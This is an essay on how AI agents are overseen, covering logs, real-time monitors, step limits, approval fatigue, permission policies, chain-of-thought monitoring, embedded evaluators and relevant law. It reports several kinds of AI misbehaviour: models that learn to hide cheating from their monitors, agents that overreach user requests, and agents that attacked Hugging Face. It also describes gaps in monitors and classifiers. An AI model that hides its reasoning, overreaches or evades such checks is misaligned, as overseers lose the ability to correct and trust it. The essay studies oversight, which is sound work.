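If a developer takes away an agent's tools, its overseers have only text to read. Otherwise, they have to decide how much of its activity to record and how much of that record someone should examine. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) describes three ways to find out where, why, how and by whom agents are used. An agent identifier is a label on something an agent produces, such as a payment request, showing that it came from an AI agent and perhaps which one. Real-time monitoring checks activity as it happens, so that someone can interrupt it. An activity log records what happened for later investigation.

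Chan and colleagues offer these as options and want more research on their harms. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) holds that both developers and regulators should prioritize visibility. Neither work settles how much visibility is enough, and people who design or regulate agents have given three answers.

### Three answers

Some want everything an agent does to be observable, meaning that an overseer could find out about it afterwards. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends recording each agent's actions, messages to other agents and intermediate outputs, so that investigators can reconstruct what led to a failure. It adds that AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, requires such records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) treats an agent's log as covering all its inputs and outputs, and favours separate logs for the model and for each piece of software around it. OpenAI's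 goal of monitoring the chain of thought wherever a model has tools comes close to this position. Recording everything is attractive because nobody knows beforehand which record an investigation will need, as OpenAI found with its agents' message board.

Chan and colleagues hold instead that observation should grow with the stakes. An agent that trades on financial markets might face monitoring at least as strict as a human trader's, while a summary or sample of a less risky agent's actions might be enough. Some companies already build agents this way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes three tiers in OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites. Operator asks the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences, requires the user's active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines the riskiest tasks. The weakness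 of this approach is that somebody has to judge the risk before seeing what the agent does. OpenAI's mistaken trust in isolation, for example, is also partly why it monitored so little of its testing.

A third group would limit what agents can bring about, so that overseers have less to watch. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, is mainly worried about human extinction and other irreversible catastrophes. He notes that most ways of measuring an agent's impact require observing the state of its environment, which nobody can do fully in the open world. The agent's own actions are much easier to observe, so he proposes limiting how many it may take in a row without human involvement. The limit would rise one action at a time. For example, if experience showed that sequences of up to 50 actions carry very low risk, a regulator could treat sequences of 51 as low risk and allow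 them too, then collect evidence at that length before going further.

This argument assumes that no single action is very dangerous in normal circumstances. Osogami thinks developers can recognise harmful actions and exclude them. But a payment or an email may be harmless or ruinous depending on its details and recipient, and an agent can send it in one step. So limits on the number of steps need to be combined with limits on money, data and destinations. Such limits take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

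### Other people's data

An agent that answers a company's email reads messages from people who may not know it exists, and a complete log of its inputs includves those messages. Chan and colleagues warn that if agents take over many human tasks, information about agents will be information about people. That information will also be easier to collect, because it passes through the few companies that run the agents, and those companies or a government could misuse it.

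One reply is to monitor without storing anything. Chan and colleagues compare this to a messaging service that automatically deletes harmful messages but keeps no chat history. By 2024 some cloud companies offered business customers a similar arrangement, though Google's version kept logs for 72 hours. But such a monitor can detect only problems that are recognisable at the time. Chan and colleagues imagine an agent that screens, interviews and hires staff for a company over several years. If it is biased, nobody may be able to tell from any one decision, and the worst consequences may appear only when someone compares many companies, which would require old logs.

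Another reply is to keep the logs but restrict who can read them. A regulator might see only summary statistics, or records without names, and have to show a compelling need before learning whose agent did something. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* proposes keeping complete logs for an initial period, and for longer if an investigation needs them or if the agent works where incidents are more likely or more serious. This seems a sensible compromise, but it fails when a harm is discovered after the logs have been deleted. If a company deletes its logs after 90 days and discovers after 120 that its agent sent the company's price list to a competitor, nobody can trace how it happened.

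Limiting access avoids part of the problem, because data that an agent never reads can't enter its log. Many users already favour such limits. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of those surveyed, 61.7 per cent said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 58.9 per cent said the same of email and other personal information. But an agent that answers email has to read it, so its overseers still have to choose what to keep in the log.

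### Requests that people approve unread

Watching also takes time and attention. Anthropic has measured the approval fatigue that OWASP warns of, using Claude Code, its programming agent. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of requests for permission. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, since most requests are probably harmless. So Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, the company replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command.

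Of 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused the command. About 17 per cent refused when it came early in the session, but about 5 per cent did after 50 or more earlier requests. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89 per cent). Testers refused six of the commands it let through, so having a person check every command as well would have raised the total only to 943 (89.6 per cent).

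These are a company's figures about its own product, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have taken less care than usual. But the gap is very large, and the decline during a session is hard to explain except by waning attention. Anthropic also reports that the classifier, even after improvements, missed 7 per cent of the attacks Apollo Research designed to defeat it. Anthropic has made the classifier the default for most individual users and small teams, and in October announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

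Practitioners' own accounts are more flattering. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, which allowed more than one answer, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skim them and 20.6 per cent said they approve by default. Most also said they check more closely when an agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so they already adjust their attention to the stakes. But their attention also depends on other things, such as deadlines. One interviewee who had three hours to deliver some work described reading nothing. Another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

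Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether setting rules in advance helps users prevent overreach. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. A second decided only on actions that an automated reviewer passed to them. The third first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

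Yan found that the people who set rules did worst, blocking 20.1 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions than people who decided every action individually, after adjusting for differences between people and actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they had mostly not decided anything in advance. When the agent asked about an excessive action, they approved it 66.8 per cent of the time, compared with 40.3 per cent in the group that saw every action. Setting rules may have made them feel protected, but the experiment can't show why they approved more. Some may also have welcomed the extra help, since all 31 people whom the agent asked about calling the airport to confirm a flight agreed.

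The 16 "never" rules, however, stopped all 31 excessive actions they covered. Yan's results are therefore evidence only against limits that users can waive at the last moment. They also suggest that a firm or toolmaker may have to set binding limits, because ordinary users prefer limits they can waive.

Given these measurements, it is unrealistic to rely on people to watch everything. Osogami's limit has the same problem if a person has to authorise each new run of T steps, since she may start approving those without reading them too. People can still be useful if they see fewer, more important requests. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents, but only 3 per cent of its requests for permission. They may be reading the plans more closely, or the plans may contain more to disagree with.

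### Models that run elsewhere

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that make it up, so anyone can download and run the model without the developer seeing its tool calls. In 2024, Chan and colleagues thought that companies running agents for their users would still account for a substantial share of agent activity, because the most capable models were available only through such companies. That argument weakens as open-weight models improve.

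Chan and colleagues also consider who else could observe agents. Companies that rent out computing power could notice very large deployments by how much computing they use, but would miss an agent running on someone's own machine. Banks, shops and other services could refuse requests from agents without a trusted identifier. An agent could get around this by using a website as a person would, so a service might require proof that the user is human for risky transactions.

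These measures would also create dangers. A few companies provide most rented computing, so asking them to monitor their customers would come close to monitoring much of society. If important services accepted only certified agents, people would have to use the certified companies' products, no matter how intrusive the logging. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring identifiers only for the riskiest services, such as laboratories that handle pathogens, and supporting free software so that people who run their own agents can identify them too.

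Nobody can record everything an open-weight agent does. Limiting its effects is more feasible. A bank's payment limit, for example, applies no matter which model requests the payment or whether anyone can read that model's reasoning. But the limit protects only against what the agent does through that bank.

### Reasoning that training can change

Overseers can also make a model's reasoning less revealing by penalising what they see in it. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI found that penalising a model for reasoning openly about cheating can teach it to hide its intention and go on cheating. OpenAI says it hides the chain of thought from the automated graders that score a model's work in training, so that a model gets no higher score for making its reasoning look innocent. Monitors and staff can still read the reasoning and raise an alarm, as long as their alarms don't affect the score.

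Someone who wants everything to be observable can accept this, because it restricts how trainers use the reasoning, not who can read it. The restriction may not be enough, since GPT-6 Astra's reasoning became less informative even though OpenAI knows of no significant direct pressure on it. Overseers who depend on the chain of thought therefore also need other evidence, and limits that still hold if the reasoning misleads them.

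### Who should do the observing

No single observer sees all four layers of an agent's activity, from its reasoning to its later effects in the world.

| Observer | Best placed to see | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Reasoning and tool calls of the models it runs | What happens in a customer's business afterwards |
| Firm using the agent | Orders, payments and deliveries in its own records | Reasoning that the developer doesn't share |
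| Outside auditor | The developer's monitoring and its record of incidents | Customers' data, and whatever the auditor has no time to read |
| Government | Patterns across many firms | Daily activity, unless it collects data on a scale that threatens privacy |

They can work together if records link each act to an agent. In an example from Chan and colleagues, a regulator hears that an agent is running financial scams, uses the identifier on its transactions to find the company that runs it, and asks the company to investigate the agent or shut it down. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends giving even identical copies of an agent separate identities.

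Developers can observe their models best, but they also have an interest in reassuring people about them. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders who test only a finished model could not have caught the events that led to the attack on Hugging Face, because those events began much earlier in development, and would have learned little about whether OpenAI's monitors covered all its work. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside the company with the same access as employees. It stands to gain from this because it is trying to become such an evaluator, but OpenAI's monitoring did have the kind of gaps it describes.

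Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already let METR use their most capable internal models and read the raw chains of thought for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). That exercise covered one month. In September, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace of development, Anthropic promised to bring in evaluators on a continuing basis, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same.

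Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. The team has six members, according to a French press report, Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may demand cuts only in narrow categories fixed beforehand, and METR may say publicly if it thinks the cuts go too far. The evaluators can't see customers' data, protected exchanges with lawyers or, generally, the design of the models. They are therefore well placed to check how Anthropic oversees its own agents, but much less able to learn what those agents do for customers.

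Anthropic compares giving independent researchers employee-level access to the way regulators place examiners inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says that banks get whole teams with decades of practice, and that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests narrowing the job by having developers state specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or refute. For example, a single unmonitored training run would refute the claim that monitors cover every run. Evaluators would still miss problems that no claim mentions.

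OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, welcomes the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI presents them as fulfilling a different commitment, the voluntary White House accord that it and other companies signed in September.

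Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. According to a CNBC report that Formosa Deportiva reprinted as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), OpenAI dismissed three employees that autumn, and two of them believe it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes their account and says all three broke its rules on sensitive information. The same report also covers the unsettled question of who should pay evaluators, since an auditor funded by a developer may hesitate to criticise it.

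### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes observation depend on the stakes, with special rules for "high-risk" systems such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether people qualify for credit. These systems must automatically record events that help to identify risks, and the companies that supply or use them must generally keep the logs for at least six months. The people who oversee them must be able to understand their output, override it and stop the system. Under the Act, overseers should also stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system's output, a tendency that the testers who approved dangerous commands seem to have shown.

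None of these duties applies yet. Most now begin in December 2027, as Glassman (2026) notes in *Agentic AI Governance Doesn’t Have to Be Complicated*, and those for AI built into regulated products begin in August 2028. Even then, they won't require a record of every action, or of what happens later outside the system. They won't normally cover an agent that orders conveyor belts. The Act also exempts most research and testing before a product reaches the market, and OpenAI's agents were at that stage when they attacked Hugging Face.

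Singapore's guidance on AI agents, published in January 2026, is closer to the third answer. Glassman explains that it asks organisations to choose suitable uses first, then limit each agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data. What an agent does within those limits goes unrecorded unless the organisation also keeps logs.

In November 2026, the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, released a framework for examining banks' use of AI. *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the framework mainly targets generative AI and agents, and that controls become stricter as the possible consequences grow. But the framework creates no new duties and describes what a bank "may" document, so an examiner may find no record of an agent's work beyond what existing rules require. It does not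 cover agents outside banking.

Companies can fill some of these gaps through contracts. Mayer Brown's *Contracting To Address Agentic AI Governance* (2026) notes that laws such as the EU's and Colorado's divide duties between those who develop an AI system and those who use it. It advises companies to specify who bears which duty, how much human oversight the agent needs and who may audit it. At the factory whose agent orders conveyor belts, the contract may determine whether anyone can read the agent's reasoning and how long the developer keeps the logs.
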